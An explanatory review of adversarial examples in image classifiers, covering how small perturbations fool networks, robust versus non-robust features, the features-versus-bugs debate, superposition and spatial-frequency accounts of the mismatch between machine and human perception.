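# Distribution mismatch between machine and human perception, and adversarial vulnerability

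## What are the two distributions, and what is an adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm uses labelled examples to set the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. On photographs like those in its training set, a good network makes about as few mistakes as a person. It also fails in two ways that people don't. An attacker can make the network change its answer from "panda" to some other animal by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. A network can also return a confident label for an image that looks to people like television static.

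One family of explanations attributes both failures to a mismatch between the range of images over which training shapes a network's answers and the range that people experience, recognise and tell apart. Researchers call both ranges "distributions", but the word has a strict meaning when applied to networks and at least three meanings when applied to people.

By 2004, spammers could beat learned spam filters by padding their messages with innocent words. The work on images goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, found one for every image they tried, and named the results adversarial examples. Some of these images also fooled networks they were not built for. Between two small networks that classify handwritten digits, about 20% of the images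 built against the larger network fooled the smaller one, and about 7% of those built against the smaller fooled the larger. Stronger random noise fooled neither. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the method works out whether brightening or darkening it raises the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that does.

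### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A training set is a sample. Behind it stands the input distribution, the probability distribution $P$ from which the training images and their labels come. Developers want a low average error over the whole of $P$ (the true risk, $R$). Since nobody has $P$ itself, the algorithm lowers the average error on the sample instead (the empirical risk, $\hat R$):

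$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ a penalty for a wrong answer. The names of the two distributions follow the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). As *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out, developers know the training distribution only through the dataset and cannot observe the distribution that later inputs will come from. They usually assume that the two are the same.

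Neither formula has a term for images that $P$ never produces. Two networks that agree on everything $P$ produces have the same true risk even if they disagree everywhere else, so more data from $P$ could not be used to choose between them. Both networks still give outputs for images that $P$ never produces. The architecture and training algorithm determine those outputs, and nobody has checked them against labels. These unchecked images make up almost all of the input space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, while the number of possible images of that size has about 7,400 digits.

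To test a network on inputs unlike its training data, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to one trained on handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever it assigned some digit a probability above one half. It did so for 98% of the images, with an average confidence of 93% on those errors. They could train the network to reject this noise completely without losing accuracy on digits, but it made the errors again on images one gradient step away from the noise. A different type of model, which is confident only near stored points, made no such errors, but it generalised poorly, so simply switching to it is not a remedy.

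### Three meanings of the human distribution

The closest human equivalent of an input distribution is visual experience, meaning everything that has reached a person's eyes. This is a distribution in the ordinary statistical sense, but people see a continuous stream, mostly without labels, rather than a finite set of labeled images, and they keep learning during any experiment. Researchers can list every image a network was trained on but can only guess at what a person has seen, so testing both on "unfamiliar" images is never an equal comparison.

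Other writers mean all the images that people would call a cat. Strictly speaking, this is a set with no probabilities attached, and it contains many images that no one has ever seen, such as a cat with green fur and a top hat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use this meaning in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they compare the images that a network confidently accepts as cats with the ones that people accept.

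Noticeable difference is a separate concept because it concerns whether a person can tell two images apart. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that this depends on how long the person has to decide and whether they have any motive to look for a difference.

The green cat shows how much these meanings can differ. It is outside everyone's experience but still belongs to the category "cat", and anyone can tell it from an ordinary cat. An argument that infers "people would not recognise this" from "people have never seen this" switches from one meaning to another.

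### The human judge in the definition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs while people still see the original content. Deciding whether people still see that content takes human judgment, and the standard varies. Szegedy and colleagues describe the change as imperceptible, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes two pictures that look identical to the human eye. A looser standard allows visible changes as long as people would still put the input in the same category, such as recognizing a panda as a panda.

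Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, with no requirement that the change be small. They sort attackers by how freely they can choose or change the input. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the changes, while a spammer can build an image from scratch. As of 2018, the researchers had found no compelling case of a real system in which an attacker would need to make a change that no one could detect.

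Asking a person to judge every candidate image is slow, so researchers usually use a formula instead. They write the change as a list of numbers $\delta$, one for each input value, measure its size with a norm, and forbid anything above a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line length, and $L_0$ counts how many values changed. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) state the usually unspoken premise that the budget should be small enough for every image within it to keep its true label. They take their budgets from earlier literature.

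The premise is doubtful in both directions. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any of these norms, so the formula excludes some changes that hardly anyone would notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, found that no pixel norm fits human perception, and neither did several alternatives, including a similarity index and distances inside a deep network. It also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of them because other papers had.

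The formula also permits changes that destroy the content. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that their most robust network got wrong. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labeled these images. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the right label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, all within the standard budget. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the image's class. The team estimated average human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%. That estimate relies on only three human raters, all from inside the project, and assumes that people would get the other 7,371 images right. Still, the raters did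 about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the small size of the photographs can't fully explain their errors.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) includes human judgment in the search for an attack. The search pauses at intervals so that a person can pick the best-looking candidates, and it converges within a few rounds. Most of the field still uses norms instead.

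### How small the standard budget is

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 input values. Scale them to run from 0 to 1. The standard budget is an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, about 3% of the range for each value. If every value moves by the full amount, the squared length of the change is

$$3072\times\left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2\approx 3.0$$

For comparison, pick two points at random in the unit cube of 3,072 dimensions. Each coordinate contributes 1/6 on average to the squared distance, and the total comes to 512. In plain distance that is 1.7 against 22.6, so an attacker may travel at most about a thirteenth of the way between two random points. (Random points are images of static, so this is a yardstick for the space and says little about the distance between two photographs.)

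Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small step can be enough using a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of $n$ inputs moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. At the CIFAR-10 budget, that is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is only about $1.7m$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, so a small per-pixel limit offers less protection for larger images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them, but granted that this does not account for every mistake.

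Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial changes with random noise. When they covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. It labelled none correctly after adversarial changes that were far smaller and left the digits easy for people to read.

### Attacks, scores and the standard defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how the error responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Testing every permitted change is infeasible, because each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings. Published figures are therefore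 upper bounds on the share of images that the model would classify correctly under every permitted change, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later researchers found weaker than first reported.

AutoAttack is the usual remedy for this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning. Two increase the model's error step by step, with automatic step sizes and a different measure of error for each. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth is a black-box method. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients,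 random behaviour or an internal optimisation loop, because these features tend to obstruct the attacks without making the model much more robust.

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It changes the training objective to

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

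In the version that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the inner step starts from a random change within the budget. It then moves each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the error and trims any total change beyond 8/255, ten times in all. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the error on the result. The label $y$ is copied from the original photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. If an attack has turned a horse into something else, the copied label is wrong.

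An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024, and reports an average robust accuracy of 53%. The most robust model scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best undefended classifier. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right about invalid images, people would score about 90% on this kind of test, which makes 90% a fairer target than 100%.

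### Inputs from another distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a distribution other than the reference one, so the term only makes sense relative to a stated reference. A photograph of a bicycle is OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no bicycle class, but familiar to the person who took it. A semantic shift introduces a class absent from training, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the bicycle as its example. A covariate shift changes the appearance of the inputs but keeps their labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. A widely used survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), also lists adversarial examples under covariate shift, but they fit the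 category loosely. Night-time images come from a distribution that a developer can sample, whereas an attacker who works from a model's weights produces different images as soon as the developer retrains it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that in this case there is no fixed distribution for a defender to detect.

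## Do models rely on image patterns that people cannot see?

People tell cats from dogs in photographs by features such as ears, snouts and tails. Standard training minimizes a network's average error on the input distribution, so the network can learn any pattern that reduces that error, whether or not people can see it. If cat photographs also carried a pixel pattern too faint for people to notice, a network that used it would make fewer mistakes. An attacker who reversed the pattern would then change the network's answer without altering the ears or tail.

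Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard image datasets contain patterns that people cannot see, that these patterns predict labels even on new photographs, and that much of networks' adversarial vulnerability comes from relying on them. If so, the mismatch is between the patterns that predict labels in the input distribution and the differences people notice.

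### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the input distribution. "How furry is this image?" would be one, if someone wrote it down as a formula. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

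$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the most damaging change that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within a perturbation budget. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can reverse its prediction. The data determine which features are useful, but researchers choose $\Delta$, usually to approximate the changes people don't notice. Which features count as robust therefore depends partly on people.

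In this model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and returns the sign of the sum. Standard training increases each feature's weight according to how useful the feature is. The robust formula affects the weights only when training includes it, as adversarial training does.

A construction from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, shows how features that are nearly worthless one by one can dominate a classifier. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each of which is random noise with standard deviation 1 around a mean of $\eta$ times the label. Take $d=400$ and $\eta=0.1$. A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging all 400 leaves the mean at 0.1 times the label but shrinks the noise to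 $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$, so the average has the right sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.05}\right)=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. That beats the strong feature. Now let an attacker shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label, a fifth of the noise that each of them has anyway. The mean of the average moves from 0.1 to $-0.1$, and accuracy becomes

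$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1-0.2}{0.05}\right)=\Phi(-2)\approx 2.3\%$$

The same shift cannot flip the strong feature, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$. Under attack, each weak feature's correlation with the label falls from 0.1 to $-0.1$, while the strong feature's falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, many tiny changes add up. The example also explains why a classifier would use these weights, since each of the 400 features carries real information about the label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their construction, with an attack budget of at least $2\eta$, any classifier that errs on a share $e$ of clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most $19e$. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, even with unlimited training data. The classifier that uses only the strong feature is right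 95% of the time with or without the attack.

This trade-off is a property of the example and may not hold for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training doesn't find that classifier because it gives weight to a feature that is predictive but fragile and unnecessary.

### Rebuilding the training set

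To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set in two ways. First they tried to take the non-robust features out. They began with a network that they had adversarially trained against changes of $L_2$ length up to 0.5, which is less than a third of the length that the standard $L_\infty$ budget allows. For each training photograph $x$ they picked another training photograph at random and altered it in 1,000 small steps, so as to solve

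$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ gives the values in the network's last internal layer, the one just before the label. They then gave the altered image $x_r$ the label of $x$. The result keeps what the robust network responds to in $x$. Everything else comes from the random starting photograph, which has no connection with the label and so should be useless for predicting it.

Next they trained a new network on these images, without adversarial attacks, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

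| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Under attack, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Under attack, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, "robustified" photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

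So changing only the training data produced a somewhat robust network. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not lower its accuracy much further. Other architectures gave the same result, which is evidence against the idea that the images merely encode the first network's weights. But at the larger budget, the network has less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives.

The more surprising experiment has the opposite aim, which is to leave only the non-robust features as a guide to the label.

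1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that takes the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the photograph, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the result and test it on the original, correctly labelled test photographs.

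To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Under the next-class rule, for example, each photograph of a bird is changed invisibly towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The new network still classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% under the next-class rule, where guessing would give 10%. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine broad groups of classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Accuracy there was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% under the next-class rule.

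The next-class rule is the harder test because the visible content is misleading. In that training set, everything that looks like a cat has the label "deer", the next class after "cat", so a network that relied on visible shape would call a real cat a deer. The new network gave such shifted answers for 16.2% of the test photographs and correct answers for 43.7%, so the faint patterns influenced it more than the visible content did. When the team built the dataset the same way but with an adversarially trained network, whose answers small perturbations rarely change, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct answers and 65.5% shifted ones.

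The account also explains Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class dataset. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

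### Distance for the model and distance for people

Three years earlier, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) had formalized the idea that vulnerability comes from a mismatch with human perception. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, they criticized existing definitions for leaving out the process that produces the true labels, which they added as an "oracle". For photographs the oracle is human annotators, while for malware it can be a virtual machine that opens a file and records what it does.

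The framework splits both the classifier $f_1$ and the oracle $f_2$ into two steps. A feature step, $g_1$ or $g_2$, turns the input into a list of features, and a simple decision step turns the list into a label. Each feature space has its own distance, $d_1$ for the model and $d_2$ for the oracle. An adversarial example for $x$ is then an input $x'$ with

$$f_1(x)\neq f_1(x'),\qquad d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2,\qquad f_2(x)=f_2(x')$$

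In words, the model changes its answer while the oracle keeps its own and finds the two inputs close together. Assume that the model gives the same label to almost all pairs of inputs that are close by its own distance. Wang and colleagues' main theorem then states that the model is safe against all adversarial examples exactly when closeness for the oracle guarantees closeness for the model:

$$d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2\ \Rightarrow\ d_1\big(g_1(x),g_1(x')\big)<\delta_1$$

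One superfluous feature breaks the guarantee. Suppose the oracle sorts inputs by a single feature $a$, and the model has learned to sort them by $a+b$, where $b$ happens to rise and fall with $a$ in the data. On ordinary inputs the model may be right every time. But an attacker can change $b$ and leave $a$ alone, which doesn't affect the oracle's distance but increases the model's until $a+b$ crosses the decision boundary. High accuracy on clean data doesn't prevent this, since the model is accurate precisely because $b$ is a good predictor. Leaving out a feature that the oracle needs lowers accuracy but doesn't create this kind of vulnerability. For example, a model that gives every input the same label is completely robust, though it is useless as a classifier.

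(Read literally, the result covers any superfluous feature that the model extracts. A decision step that gave the feature zero weight could not be fooled through it, so the condition that matters is use.)

Wang and colleagues define their distance $d_2$ by what matters for the task, not by what people can notice. They note that annotators who read a handwritten digit ignore the background, so a bright smear in a corner would be easy to see but would count as no distance. Their human distribution is thus closer to what people would put in a category than to which differences people notice. They also give no way to measure $d_2$ for people and don't say how large a change in pixels an attacker would need.

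Ilyas and colleagues derived a case where both distances are explicit. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite centres and the same spread, given by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best classifier measures distance relative to the spread, so a small step in a direction where the data hardly vary counts as a large one. The attacker pays for ordinary straight-line distance, at a price $C$. The attack then adds

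$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d$$

to the classifier's loss, where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the variances along the cloud's main axes. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two distances agree up to scale. Take two dimensions, a total variance of 2 and $C=4$. Variances of 1 and 1 give an added loss of about 1.6, and variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give about 3.4. Most of the second figure comes from the narrow direction. Adversarial training in this model blends the two distances, and the classifier becomes less sensitive in narrow directions even where they help to tell the classes apart. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as a way of imposing a human preference that the data do not contain.

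### Features or bugs?

The word "bug" here means a quirk of one trained network that predicts nothing about new photographs. The two accounts lead to different predictions.

If perturbations carry real features, a new network trained on perturbed and relabelled photographs should do well on normal ones, whereas quirks would teach it nothing about the true classes. Attacks on features should also transfer to separately trained networks, because the features are in the data, while an attack on a quirk should fool only the network that has it. Better training and more data should remove quirks but leave the network vulnerable through features, as with the 400 weak features. Filtering the data should make a network more robust only if the data contributed to its vulnerability.

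In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments by other researchers on the paper, along with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) challenged the first version of the relabelling experiment, suspecting that the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack can change it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling destroys the feature's link to the label, but an attack towards "cat" then raises the feature by up to 0.1 and restores a little of the link. Goh attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point for random targets but pointed to the next-class rule, under which robust features indicate the wrong label and a small perturbation can't reverse them. That seems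 right, so the 43.7% is the figure to rely on.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and built attacks that behave like bugs. A standard attack moves a photograph towards the target class, and the route may well run through real features of that class. (Pushing a dog towards "plane" might make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky.) To avoid this, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes that fooled his main network while the other ten, on average, still gave the right answer. In symbols, the search minimises

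$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten. At the standard $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the main network 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard attack, which managed 99.6%. But they gave the intended wrong answer on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the standard attack.

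He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next-class rule. A network trained on his perturbed images classified 2.5% of normal photographs correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class. It had learned to recognize the visible content under the wrong names, as a person would. Many adversarial examples therefore carry no useful features, and an attacker can find them easily.

In Nakkiran's experiment with the standard attack, networks trained on the attack's images were right on 23.7% of normal photographs and gave the shifted answer on 40.4%. The first figure is more than twice the rate of guessing, but visible content still outweighed the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and budgets differ. With an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, five times the one in the original experiment, Nakkiran's networks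 were right on 33.2% and gave the shifted answer on 27.3%. How strongly a network prefers the invisible pattern evidently depends on the details of the setup.

A toy problem in the same comment shows that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near $-1$ or $+1$ and a little noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

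Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and a footnote in the original paper confirms this. They had claimed only that fixing bugs would not be enough. They also observed that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer to other models and that models trained on them do not learn useful features, as their account of transfer predicts. His result also falls on the trend line they had drawn through their five architectures. Little factual disagreement remained after this exchange. Some adversarial examples come from features and others from bugs, the usual attacks find those that contain features, and the original paper's title is stronger than the claim in its text. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular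 set of weights.

The definition is harder to defend. Nakkiran called it vacuous because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data, so every distribution has non-robust features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related example, a feature made by adding a useless, fragile part to a useful, robust one. This feature meets the definition but is not evidence of hidden information in images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said that their experiment shows more than their definition does. An attack on such a mixture flips only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on normal photographs, and theirs did not.

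The relabelling experiment also leaves open what the patterns are. They may not be alien to people at all. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker might then imitate whiskers too faintly for a person to see them. What people miss, on this view, is the weak version of a familiar pattern, and the mismatch is one of sensitivity. (Whether networks favour other spatial detail than people do is a separate empirical matter.)

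### Features for which kind of learner?

All of these experiments trained networks to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the non-robust patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the matching procedure from the first experiment above, and trained networks on each version by three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal values to altered copies of the same image, masked modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches on normal photographs.

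For label-based training, the ratios derived from the 2019 work are 0.854 for the robust images and 0.823 for the non-robust ones. Across all four methods, the worst ratio was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, contrastive learning got 0.775 from the robust images and 0.074 from the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compare them to a meaningless marker planted in the training images.

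This is good evidence about how widely networks share the patterns, but the word "real" in the title depends on defining a real feature as one that serves every method. Ilyas and colleagues required only that it predict the label in the data. The test also uses a non-robust dataset in which the visible content of each image comes from a randomly chosen photograph and is unrelated to the label. A network that learns without labels is likely to learn that visible content and therefore score badly. The low ratios show that such methods do not pick up the faint patterns, but the patterns may still predict the labels well. The results do weaken the claim that the data alone determine which fragile patterns a network learns, since the training objective also matters.

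Li and colleagues also weakened the evidence from the first experiment. A network trained in the ordinary way on robustified images was 12.37% accurate under AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, half the standard one. With label-free training, accuracy fell as low as 0.23%. The original result used an $L_2$ budget, so the findings are compatible, but the robustness gained by filtering the data is narrow.

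### Vulnerability from crowded representations

A different explanation places the weak signals inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) builds on an idea from interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally. The idea is that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activation values, and that a layer of $n$ units can represent many more than $n$ features if few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. Because there are more directions than units, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. On normal inputs this interference is small, and the network learns thresholds that suppress it.

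An attacker can make the interference from many features add up. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 80 others, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.1. Each adds 0.01 to the target, for a total of 0.8, nearly as much as if the target feature were present. These small contributions add up like the 400 signals in the weak-feature example, except that they come from how the model stores features rather than from patterns in the data.

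Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. They controlled superposition, or how densely the features are packed, by changing how often each feature appears, since rarer features lead to more of it. Across 30 such networks, more superposition meant more vulnerability to changes 10% as long as the average input, except for a dip in vulnerability where features pair up in opposite directions. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition, and in the networks they compared, interference was about twice as high in the non-robust one as in the robust one.

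The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can measure superposition in a trained image classifier. As a proxy, Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. The error was lower for classifiers trained against stronger attacks, as one would expect if they packed fewer features together. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean images did, by a factor of 2.8 in the network's last stage for a multi-step attack. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that superposition causes the vulnerability in these networks, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to vary it directly there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), from another group, also connects attacks with interference,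 using synthetic toy models and public datasets. A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for an attack through overlapping features doesn't establish that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

The relabelling experiment can't distinguish between superposition and features in the data as the cause of vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis read the perturbations as combinations of individually useful components, so a new network could learn something true from them under either explanation. A network with enough room to store every feature separately would be a better test. After ordinary training, it should resist attack if superposition is the main cause and remain vulnerable if the data are, as the weak-feature classifier does. That classifier only averages its inputs and has no superposition, yet a shift of 0.2 still defeats it, so superposition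 can't be necessary for vulnerability in general. How much superposition contributes in real image classifiers is unknown, because nobody has yet found a way to remove it from one and attack the resulting model.

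## Do models and people use different spatial detail and texture?

If an attacker can fool a network by imitating a cat's whiskers too faintly for people to see, the network is more sensitive than people to some kinds of detail. Researchers have looked for evidence that networks use finer detail than people do and that they give texture more weight than shape. There is evidence for both, though the evidence on texture is weaker than it first looked, and neither difference explains adversarial vulnerability by itself.

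### Fine grain and broad outline

When you look at a photograph of a cat through half-closed eyes, you can still see the large patches of light and dark, but not the individual hairs. Spatial frequency is a precise way to describe this difference. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own stripe width, direction and contrast, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies are enough to show the cat's rough shape against a pale sofa, but its hairs need high frequencies, and sharp edges need both. An image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for networks trained on ImageNet, can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side, because each cycle takes at least two pixels.

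People can see medium-width stripes at very low contrast but need more contrast for much finer or much broader ones, and they can't see stripes beyond a certain fineness at any contrast. Which stripes in a picture are too fine to see depends on viewing distance. A picture that is 224 pixels and 5.6 cm wide, seen from about a metre away, covers three degrees of the viewer's field of vision. Its finest stripes then come to 37 cycles per degree, while someone who can just read the 20/20 line on an eye chart resolves about 30. From half the distance, the same stripes come to about 19 cycles per degree, and a person can see them if they have enough contrast. A network receives every pixel value regardless of viewing distance, so it can use patterns that are too fine or too faint for people to see.

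### Classifying by detail that people can't see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the Wang, Gao and Qi of the oracle framework, proposed this as a cause of adversarial examples in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used the Fourier transform, $\mathcal F$, which turns an image $x$ into a grid with one entry for each wave pattern and the lowest frequency at the centre. Keeping only the entries within a distance $r$ of the centre and transforming back gives the low-frequency part, $x_l$. Transforming back the remaining entries gives the high-frequency part, $x_h$, and $x=x_l+x_h$.

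For CIFAR-10 photographs with $r=12$, a person sees almost no difference between the low part and the original, and can barely see the high part. The group shows eight test photographs for which a network labelled the original and the high part correctly but mislabelled the low part.

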